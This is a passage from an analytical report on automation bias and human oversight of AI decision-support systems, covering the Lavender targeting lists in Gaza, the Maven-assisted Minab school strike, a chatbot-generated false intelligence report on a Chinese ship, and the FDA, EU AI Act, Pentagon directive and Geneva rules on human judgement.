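Another comparison raises doubts about the 90 percent figure. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names were right, the list contained 33,300 militants, but the Guardian gives a pre-war American and Israeli estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. Islamic Jihad's members might make up the difference, or the estimate might have been too low. If neither explains the gap, more than 10 percent of the names were wrong when the list was at its longest.

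B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, approved dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. The military wings had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant Lavender had probably made a mistake. If he heard a man, the army could bomb the target, usually at home, subject to a separate assessment of how many civilians would die.

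In a list of 1,000 names, a 10 percent error rate gives:

**1,000 × 0.10 = 100 wrong names**

The check could find only the women among those 100. If, for illustration, 20 were women, an officer who identified every voice correctly would remove 20 names and leave 80 wrong ones among the remaining 980, lowering the error rate from 10 to about 8 percent. The real effect may have been smaller, because B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. All of them would pass the check, as would the policemen, male relatives and namesakes of militants whom Lavender also sometimes marked. An officer could know that about 100 of the names were wrong without being able to tell which ones.

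Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A strike on someone wrongly listed could therefore kill a whole family with no militant among them.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) fairly cites Lavender as a case of people relying too much on AI, but automation bias is only part of the explanation. The clinicians who followed wrong advice had X-rays and laboratory results in front of them and could have used them better. If the officers' account is right, the army had decided that the officers did not need to look at the evidence at all.

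Some of the officers defended this decision. One argued that an officer's time was worth spending only on senior commanders, and that the army had to accept the margin of error for junior militants. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief may well have made officers worse judges, but using a program could not keep anger out of the list, because people in the same grieving army chose the threshold and lowered it when they wanted more targets.

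### The IDF's reply

In a written reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack, and that information systems were merely tools for analysts. According to the IDF, its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that each one meets the definitions in international law and its own further restrictions.

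In its reply, the IDF also accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields and said that it directs its own attacks only at military targets. It said its procedures require an individual assessment of each target's military advantage and the expected harm to civilians, and that it does not strike when that harm would be excessive. It called unguided bombs standard weaponry, said the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and rejected outright the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

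The IDF (2024) later discussed Lavender by name in a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, and described two further steps. After an analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF says a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for treating him as a target. It argues that such tools reduce errors by helping analysts find the most relevant and recent intelligence.

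### Evidence for each account

The two accounts are partly compatible. The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, when they may not have followed those rules.

The accounts do conflict over whether the army had a program that predicts who is a militant, and on this point statements on the record support the officers' account. Colonel Yoav, who headed Unit 8200's AI centre, spoke about such a program at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him on a system that "knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. The Jerusalem Post lists the steps he outlined: take known groups, calculate their close circle of contacts, calculate relevant features, and rank. According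 to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage of the lecture, he also mentioned setting a threshold and emphasised that people of "flesh and blood" make the decisions. He did not name Lavender, so he may have been describing a different tool.

There is less outside evidence about how carefully officers checked the names. The Jerusalem Post describes a press report of a debate among senior IDF officers over whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny, which suggests that the concern went beyond Abraham's sources. An article archived by the AI Incident Database quotes an IDF statement from November 2023 that acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the army's figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. This is more than twice the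 number attacked in the whole 51-day war of 2014. However, the figure isn't limited to people Lavender marked, and speed alone does not prove that nobody checked the targets.

Abraham and Szor (2026) describe, in *‘NAZA’*, a documentary for which they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. The interviews are weaker confirmation of the 2024 investigation than their number suggests, because Abraham also wrote that investigation, the soldiers are again anonymous, and the directors had already published some of the testimony, so the original six may be among the 24. A rival film, also called *Naza*, presents the war as senior IDF commanders and intelligence officers describe it. Academic papers have also repeated the original figures without adding evidence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), for example, takes its 10 percent error rate from earlier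 publications.

The six officers' accounts also differed. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the army did not approve automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war, and one said the list of people being tracked grew some weeks later. These accounts therefore can't establish how many people died because of a Lavender rating.

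Anonymous sources are still the only basis for the 37,000 names, the 90 percent sample, the moving threshold, the 20 seconds and the check for a man's voice. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge such reports unless the IDF gives full access to its systems. Without that access, nobody can fully judge the IDF's assurance that analysts examined every target either.

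### What an officer would have needed to see

To judge a name, an officer needs the evidence behind the rating, the age of that evidence, and anything that counts against it. Each could expose a different mistake that the sources described:

| What the officer sees | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|
| The calls, messages and contacts that raised the rating | The man is a militant's relative, and the calls are about family matters |
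| When each item was collected, and who has the phone now | The militant gave his phone to someone else |
| Evidence against, such as the man's job or another man with his name | He is a civil defence worker or a namesake |

Listing the reasons for a rating would solve only part of this problem. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional man called Christo, whom an army's software rates at 7 out of 10. The analyst has three minutes, nine times as long as B. spent. The software shows that about 30 percent of Christo's Facebook connections are in the opposing army, that he called its members six times in two weeks, and that cameras recorded him near one of its bases three times. The analyst skips the remaining evidence and confirms the rating. These reasons could faithfully explain the rating, but a soldier's brother who lives near the base could have the same record.

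The dates matter because people in Gaza were constantly changing phones and homes. Old data can lead to errors in other targeting systems too, and Keating reports that it likely caused an American strike on a school in Iran in 2026.

An independent check would have been harder to provide. The commander's book recommends feeding such a machine as much information as possible, including phone contacts, photographs and social media. Using more of the army's intelligence in the rating leaves less to test it against. Officers could still have learned something by listening to a call instead of relying on the fact that it took place, or by asking an analyst who had not seen the rating to assess the man from other sources.

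At 20 seconds each, one officer can approve 1,000 names in under six hours. If a proper examination took an hour, which is only a guess, 100 analysts working 12 hours a day would need about a month to get through 37,000 names. The army could have examined each name properly, but only by bombing more slowly or using a shorter list. In earlier wars, the sources said, the list held a few dozen senior commanders, and officers cross-checked the evidence against each one before the army could bomb his home.

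## The Minab school strike and the Chinese ship, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That morning, two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a city in southern Iran. American military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

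Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified victims by name and recorded at least 157 deaths, most of them children. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some earlier figures were higher. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave at least 175 in March, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, as cited in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

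Much of the public information about the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, which relied on officials familiar with an internal Pentagon inquiry. Kalinin (2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation in *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A Failure of Intelligence and Technology"), written for the Ukrainian news site Focus. The Pentagon had not released the inquiry's findings as of late November.

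### What the Maven Smart System does

American planners prepared targets with software called the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes this platform from the wider Maven programme, which also includes software that recognises targets automatically. The programme began in 2017. Democracy Now! reports that Google, an early partner, left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and that the data company Palantir took over.

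The platform combines information that analysts would otherwise have to collect from separate systems. Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), lists satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports among the platform's inputs, and Bloomberg counted more than 150 sources. Klare writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that planners used the combined information to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The Washington Post, quoted by Defense One (2026), reported that AI tools also helped plan bombing missions and assess the damage. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

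Maven also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder reports that the combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No published evidence shows that Claude helped choose the school. According to an account in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, outdated data and a greatly accelerated process were to blame, not a language model.

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). By that description, Maven is a decision support system. Bloomberg reported that the school's site was among those Maven recommended for attack on the first day.

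### How a school stayed on record as a military site

The school building had once been inside an IRGC compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall appeared between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school was still less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval installation. Bloomberg found that satellite images had shown changes for almost ten years, including walls and entrances that separated the building from the compound, while the school operated openly. The military's target database continued to list the building as an IRGC facility.

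In 2019, at least six years before the strike, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool was not linked to the official database that planners used to develop targets, and nobody entered the correction there.

The Pentagon also had teams that specialized in reducing harm to civilians, but according to Bloomberg's sources, it had cut them by about 90 percent. At US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, the team went from ten people to one, and no one on it examined the Minab site before the strike. With a list of 1,000 targets, ten people would have had 100 each, so the old team might have missed the school too. It would have had a better chance of finding the school if it had concentrated on buildings close to homes and streets, where a mistake would kill the most civilians.

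Maven cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes, Bloomberg reported. Published accounts do not show how staff had spent those hours. If they had spent them copying coordinates between systems, the faster process did little to reduce safety, but if they had spent some of them looking at recent pictures of each site, it removed a chance to notice the school.

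People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. This resembles the omission errors in the prescribing experiment, though the students knew their software was supposed to warn them. Nothing published shows that Maven had a reliable check for old intelligence at the time, so staff may have relied on a safeguard that did not exist.

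### What an approver could have checked

From a faithful Maven explanation, the person approving the strike might have learned that the database listed the site as an IRGC facility, that the site was beside a naval installation, and that it matched the first day's priorities. As with the Patriot crew and the Tornado, an accurate account of the system's reasons would not have revealed the mistake.

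The approver needed to know when someone had last confirmed the building's use. An old date would have been a reason to look at a recent satellite image or search other intelligence systems, where the 2019 note might have turned up. The school was also easy to find in public sources. Reuters described its "vivid website and yearslong online presence", as quoted in a copy of Wikipedia's article on the attack hosted by doc.surf.

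The website was a good independent check because the school had made it without help from American intelligence. A planner starting from coordinates would still have had to match the website to the right building, but an analyst can do that kind of work in an ordinary working day, without secret information.

Such a check is needed even with 150 sources. If several reports repeat the same old database entry, they seem to corroborate each other but provide only one piece of evidence. One recent photograph of the playground would have been more useful than all of them.

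### One target every 86 seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds. If one person had approved all 1,000 targets in that time without a break, the average would have been:

**86,400 ÷ 1,000 = 86.4 seconds per target**

With *k* people working in parallel on different targets, each would have had *k* times as long:

| Approvers working at any one time | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
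| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 42 | 1 hour |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

These figures assume someone is working at every hour of the day, so 12-hour shifts would require twice as many people. The number of approvers is not public. Neither is the amount of preparation they or others had done for each target before the war, so the calculation is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on the school. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Some targets may have had many hours of careful study long before the 24 hours began.

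Preparing early creates its own problem, because checks go out of date. An analyst could have spent a week examining the Minab compound before the wall went up and correctly concluded that the building was military, but in 2026 it mattered whether anyone had looked again since. Targeting also continued at a high rate after the first day. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 targets after a month, an average of about one every three minutes and 20 seconds, day and night.

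Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics made a similar complaint about speed at a Washington hearing in September.

The size of the list matters as well as the speed. Even if 99.9 percent of the targets had been correctly identified, an excellent record, a list of 1,000 would contain one mistake on average, and a list of 13,000 would contain 13. As with Lavender's lists, an approver who knew the error rate would not know which entries were wrong.

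She could, however, decide which entries to check first. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 entries relied on information nobody had confirmed for a year. At an hour per entry, five people could check them all in ten hours. These numbers are invented, and the real share of old entries could be far larger. But sorting targets by the age of their evidence would have put the school near the top of the list for a second look, provided the database recorded when someone last confirmed a building's use and not just when someone last opened the file.

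### How much the software contributed

Nobody outside the military can yet determine how much AI contributed to the strike. Central Command declined to comment on it in March, citing the inquiry. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

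Palantir's defence is partly convincing. The false entry was in a government database, and Maven did not cause people's failure to correct it for years. Planners working slowly from the same database could have chosen the same building. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies what the military already does.

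But a company's software can work as designed and still change how carefully people check. If planners stopped looking at recent images because they thought Maven had checked them, then the software contributed to the strike even though the false information came from elsewhere. To find out whether this happened, investigators would have to ask the planners what they looked at, what they believed Maven had checked, and what they would have done without it. Investigators did interview service members involved in the strike, but CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the results.

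CNN also reported that the military had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence. Such reviews have three stages. The first two ended within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third, in which analysts usually examine all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. An American official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that its findings, which reached Central Command in April, needed further work because the failures went back years. Another CNN source said the military could have done both at once.

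The delay kept the lessons from Minab among a few officers while the planners were still choosing targets in Iran. Representative Jason Crow asked the defence secretary to give a publication date by 26 October. Bloomberg had reported by then that senior officials planned to wait until after the elections on 3 November. O'Connor's article of 26 November still describes the findings as unreleased.

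David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said at a conference in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. His view is probably right, since it fits both Bloomberg's account and the Pentagon's description of how Maven works. If so, a person had final authority over the strike and used it to approve an attack on a school that the records described as a base. We would then know who may be responsible, but we would also need to know what was on that person's screen.

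### Palantir's changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. Keating describes upgrades meant to make Maven re-examine the intelligence behind a target before recommending it. The Yeshiva World, summarising Bloomberg, adds that the new version can flag anomalies and inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for reviewing planned targets.

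These changes address the right problem. Public information is especially useful because it can contradict a military database instead of repeating it. But Maven still can't correct the official database by itself. If it flags an old entry and an analyst removes the target from one list, planners who use the database in another way could still select the same building until somebody corrects the entry at the source.

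The new warnings could also make people check unflagged entries less carefully. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 entries are outdated and that planners would find 8 of them on their own, leaving 12. If planners stop looking and rely on the warnings, 5 remain when the software flags 15, but 14 remain when it flags only 6, two more than before the upgrade. No published test shows how many outdated entries the new version catches or whether staff still check the rest.

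A test would be fairly easy to set up. The military could insert old records of buildings that have since changed use into a practice list, then count how many the software flags and how many of the rest the planners catch. Without such a count, staff could again overestimate what Maven checks. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

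### A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an analyst wrote an intelligence report with the help of a chatbot. The report falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

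American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were in the air, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off. One source said the report had "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

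ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives more detail on how the error arose. The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and entered information about the ship's cargo manifest, the list of what it carried, into a chatbot. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI a second time to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.

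CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not report the ship's destination. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Access to secret databases would suggest a government system, but the analyst might have copied the material into a commercial chatbot. The accounts also do not explain why the chatbot misidentified the cargo. It may have misread a technical name on the manifest, or read the manifest correctly but linked it to an unrelated intercept. These mistakes would call for different checks.

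The most useful missing detail is how officials caught the error. They may have asked for the original manifest, consulted a specialist, or become suspicious when they learned that the analyst had used a chatbot. If a required check caught it, other commands could copy that check, but if one person happened to have doubts, the next false report might get through.

### Why the report was convincing

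The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. According to ynet, military decision-makers are used to treating the standard report format as a sign of reliability. Someone reading the claim in a chat window would at least have known that it came from a chatbot. In an official layout, it looked like the work of an analyst who had weighed the evidence. The layout worked like a justification for the claim, although it had no connection to how the chatbot had identified the cargo.

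Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term reasonably describes the analyst's mistake if the manifest contained evidence against the chatbot's answer, but no published account confirms that it did. The term is less apt for the officers who prepared the boarding, because they seem to have learned only at the last moment that AI was involved. They trusted a colleague's report, as the captain's adviser on the *Vincennes* trusted what he heard over the voice circuit. Training on chatbots' weaknesses would not have helped them much while they did not know they were reading a chatbot's work.

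Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to tell colleagues how uncertain their data was, or even to ask where it came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. One possible remedy is to require reports to give the source of every important claim. The officers would have known exactly what to check if the report had stated that a chatbot had inferred the cargo from the manifest and that nobody had confirmed it.

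### Conclusions without their evidence

The Minab target and the report on the ship both reached decision-makers as finished products. As far as the public accounts show, the people approving action did not see how old the evidence was in the first case or where it came from in the second:

| | School in Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| What reached the people approving action | A site on a list of recommended targets | An intelligence report in the standard format |
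| What they apparently did not see | How long ago anyone had confirmed the building's use | That a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| Evidence that could have exposed the error | Recent images, the analyst's 2019 note, the school's website | The manifest and the original intelligence |
| Other decisions at the same time | About 1,000 targets in a day | Not reported |
| Result | Missiles hit the school | Officials cancelled the boarding |

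The officials who saved the ship had some advantages over the planners in February. A boarding takes time to arrange, and commanders can recall aircraft and boarding teams until the last moment. An operation against a Chinese vessel was also unusual and plainly dangerous, so senior people had good reason to ask for the evidence again. The school was one entry among about a thousand, and its label made it look like an ordinary military target, so nothing about it would have attracted the same attention.

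This is why a general instruction to examine risky decisions more carefully would probably not have helped in Minab. An approver who believed the database would have seen little risk to children in attacking the site. The military would need to choose targets for a second look in a way that doesn't depend on their labels being right, such as by the age of the evidence or by random sampling.

The second look would also need independent evidence, since a planner who reopened the Minab record would have found the same entry. Officials stopped the boarding after checking what the finished report was based on. In the school's case, planners would have had to check the basis for a database entry that nobody had any particular reason to doubt, before the first missiles were launched.

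## Laws and military rules that require human judgement

The person who approved the attack on the school in Minab may have exercised all the judgment that American weapons policy requires. Rules that rely on human judgment differ in what the person must be able to do. One American medical rule depends on whether a doctor can review the reasons for a recommendation. European law also requires that the doctor be able to override the system. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to verify their targets.

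### When American medical software escapes regulation

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. Congress exempted some decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the law firm Cooley explains in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The current guidance, FDA (2026), sets out four criteria, and software has to meet all of them:

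1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic equipment, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

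Because of the first criterion, software that reads X-rays is always a device, no matter how well it explains its results. For other software, the fourth criterion makes explanation a condition of the exemption. The FDA recommends that makers identify the data the software uses and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data.

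Here, "independently" requires only that the doctor be able to form her own view of the recommendation. Unlike in an independent check, all the material she reviews may come from the software. In the blood thinner case, the software might have flagged a missing or unexpected kidney result, but not an old, normal one. One of the FDA's examples, a program that tracks how far lung patients walk, displays the date of each measurement. A date beside the kidney result could have prompted the doctor to look for a newer one.

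The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. In its own examples, the FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But it would regulate the same program as a device if the program predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, even though the explanation on the screen could be identical.

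The guidance also states that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The research is less settled, as the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* found. But the FDA's rule doesn't depend on that claim, because someone with no time to read the reasons can't review them, whether or not she is biased.

### The four criteria applied to a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Suppose a hospital program reads temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results from patients' records and sounds an alarm when it detects possible sepsis:

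| Criterion | Result for the alert |
|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met if it uses occasional readings, but not if it analyses hourly heart rates |
| Medical information | Met for occasional readings and laboratory results |
| Recommendation, not a directive | Not met, because the alarm is a specific diagnostic output |
| Independent review | Not met, because the decision is urgent |

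The alert is therefore a device, and the FDA lists a similar one among its examples. It would still be a device if the maker displayed every reading behind the alarm and cited the relevant guideline. This classification doesn't ban the alert, which could save many lives, but the maker can't avoid regulation by giving reasons to a doctor who has no time to examine them.

MYCIN would probably have had the same difficulty. It displayed its rules more fully than most modern programs could, but meningitis is an emergency.

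### What changed in 2026

The FDA issued its previous guidance on clinical decision support software in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that Congress had not written into the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for such changes in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The agency issued a corrected version on 29 January.

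The main change is to the third criterion. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the new version more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation. A single specific output still formally fails the criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's examples include a program that recommends one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The change doesn't affect the sepsis alert, because the alert also fails the fourth criterion.

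The weakness of the change is that the software may be wrong when it identifies only one appropriate option. A doctor who sees one drug has less reason to think of another. But a list isn't automatically safer. The radiologists who received five possible diagnoses from GPT-4 often chose a wrong one.

More seriously, the fourth criterion mostly concerns what the doctor receives, not whether it helps her. The FDA describes a program for ranking depression treatments that counts as a device because it doesn't supply the full reports of the studies it relies on or identify those that best match the patient. If the maker added these and the drug warnings, the program could qualify for the exemption. Yet when Jacobs and colleagues gave clinicians reasons for wrong antidepressant recommendations, the reasons did not reliably protect them from error. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need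 to test whether their design meets the criterion, but sets no minimum for how many errors clinicians should catch.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems even when a professional can review their advice. The sepsis alert would almost certainly be high-risk, since European law treats software that informs diagnosis as a medical device and usually requires an outside body to assess it. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

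Article 13 covers what the maker has to tell the hospital. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it could become dangerous, and information that helps staff interpret its output. Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system. The maker has to design it so that, as far as appropriate, they can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
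- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

Awareness of automation bias is the least promising item on this list. Many of the medical students and physicians in the earlier experiments followed bad advice despite a warning or a training course. The power to override the sepsis alert is more useful, provided the doctor can tell when to use it. To judge that, she needs time to examine the patient or find a result the software didn't have, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to give her that time. Another article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a regulator could reasonably count time as support.

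Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Except in some policing and border control cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Two people looking at the same photographs could make the same mistake, but the rule at least requires them to examine the evidence. The Act has no similar rule for diagnoses.

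Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI's role and the decision's main elements. The explanation can help someone challenge the decision, but it comes too late to help a doctor avoid a mistake. The right applies only to uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as emergency triage, and not to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient whose doctor trusted a faulty sepsis alert on an ordinary ward would probably have no such right.

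The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the annex and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so evidence of how well Article 14 works is still years away.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a Pentagon statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop.

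The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and it sets out how the military can get permission to build and use one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the required human judgment concerns how, when, where and why people use a weapon, not manual control of each attack. For example, a commander could decide to send a weapon against armoured vehicles in a certain valley for two hours, and the weapon could then choose which vehicles to hit. The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning differs between weapons and situations.

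Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development, and three must approve it before the military can use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, though the Pentagon now has to notify Congress of any waiver. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that select and fire at objects such as missiles to defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis, the systems involved in two of the worst known accidents, appear to fit this description and so could avoid the strictest check. The exemption exists because a crew that had to approve every shot could lose its base to a heavy missile attack.

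The directive addresses some of the faults in those accidents. A weapon's controls must clearly show its status, which actions the operator must perform, and which the system will perform. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to be ready, without realising that they would fire by themselves, needed that information. The directive also requires technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but it doesn't require the operator to receive an explanation before each shot.

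The directive's largest gap for decision support is that it excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends where to send a cruise missile probably isn't a weapon under the directive, though the missile is. The missile strike on the school in Minab could have complied with every rule on human judgment, since people had selected the target, while the list of recommended targets fell outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military should treat the whole chain of software, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. The rules would then cover the advice as well as the missile.

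The directive's wording may change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days and to review it every year. Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risk that a rapid revision would shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgment.

### Proposals in Congress

A week after Trump's order, a Senate committee approved an amendment that would write the 2023 directive into law. Its sponsor, Senator Mark Kelly, wants to guarantee "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told the journal that the executive branch can waive or quietly revise a directive without Congress's approval, though "quietly" is a little too strong because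 the defence secretary must notify congressional committees of changes within 30 days. Tsotniashvili also warned that the amendment might preserve the appearance of human control while actual control weakened. A law that copied the directive would keep its flexible wording and, unless Congress added to it, its exclusion of targeting software. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the amendment's path through Congress as uncertain.

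A bipartisan House bill introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Of all these texts, this comes closest to requiring an independent check. But it might not have saved the school in Minab, because the official target database was not AI either and contained the same false entry. A better rule would require a recent source that the system had not already used. The bill also accepts "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal attacks. Any one of these is enough, so a commander might comply with oversight that amounted only to a veto.

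### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States and Israel are not parties to the treaty, but governments and lawyers widely regard the duty to verify as binding on every state. The US military's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets.

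The duty to verify targets comes closer than the other rules to meeting an approver's needs, because it concerns the facts about the target rather than the reasons for a recommendation. An approver who read a faithful explanation of a Lavender rating would still not have verified that the man was a militant. The duty also applies to planners, who may have had weeks to check a building before the approver saw it.

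Much depends on what "feasible" means. A Patriot crew that expects to be hit within a minute can feasibly do very little. Planners who listed a fixed building as a target before a war began could feasibly look at a recent photograph of it. It is harder to say how far a commander may reduce the time for each target by choosing to attack a thousand of them in a day. If no urgent threat required that speed, the commander has a weak argument that checking was not feasible.

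The treaty also requires attackers who doubt whether a school is in military use to presume that it is not. That presumption helps only if someone doubts the record or knows that the building is a school.

### UN talks and an American-Chinese statement

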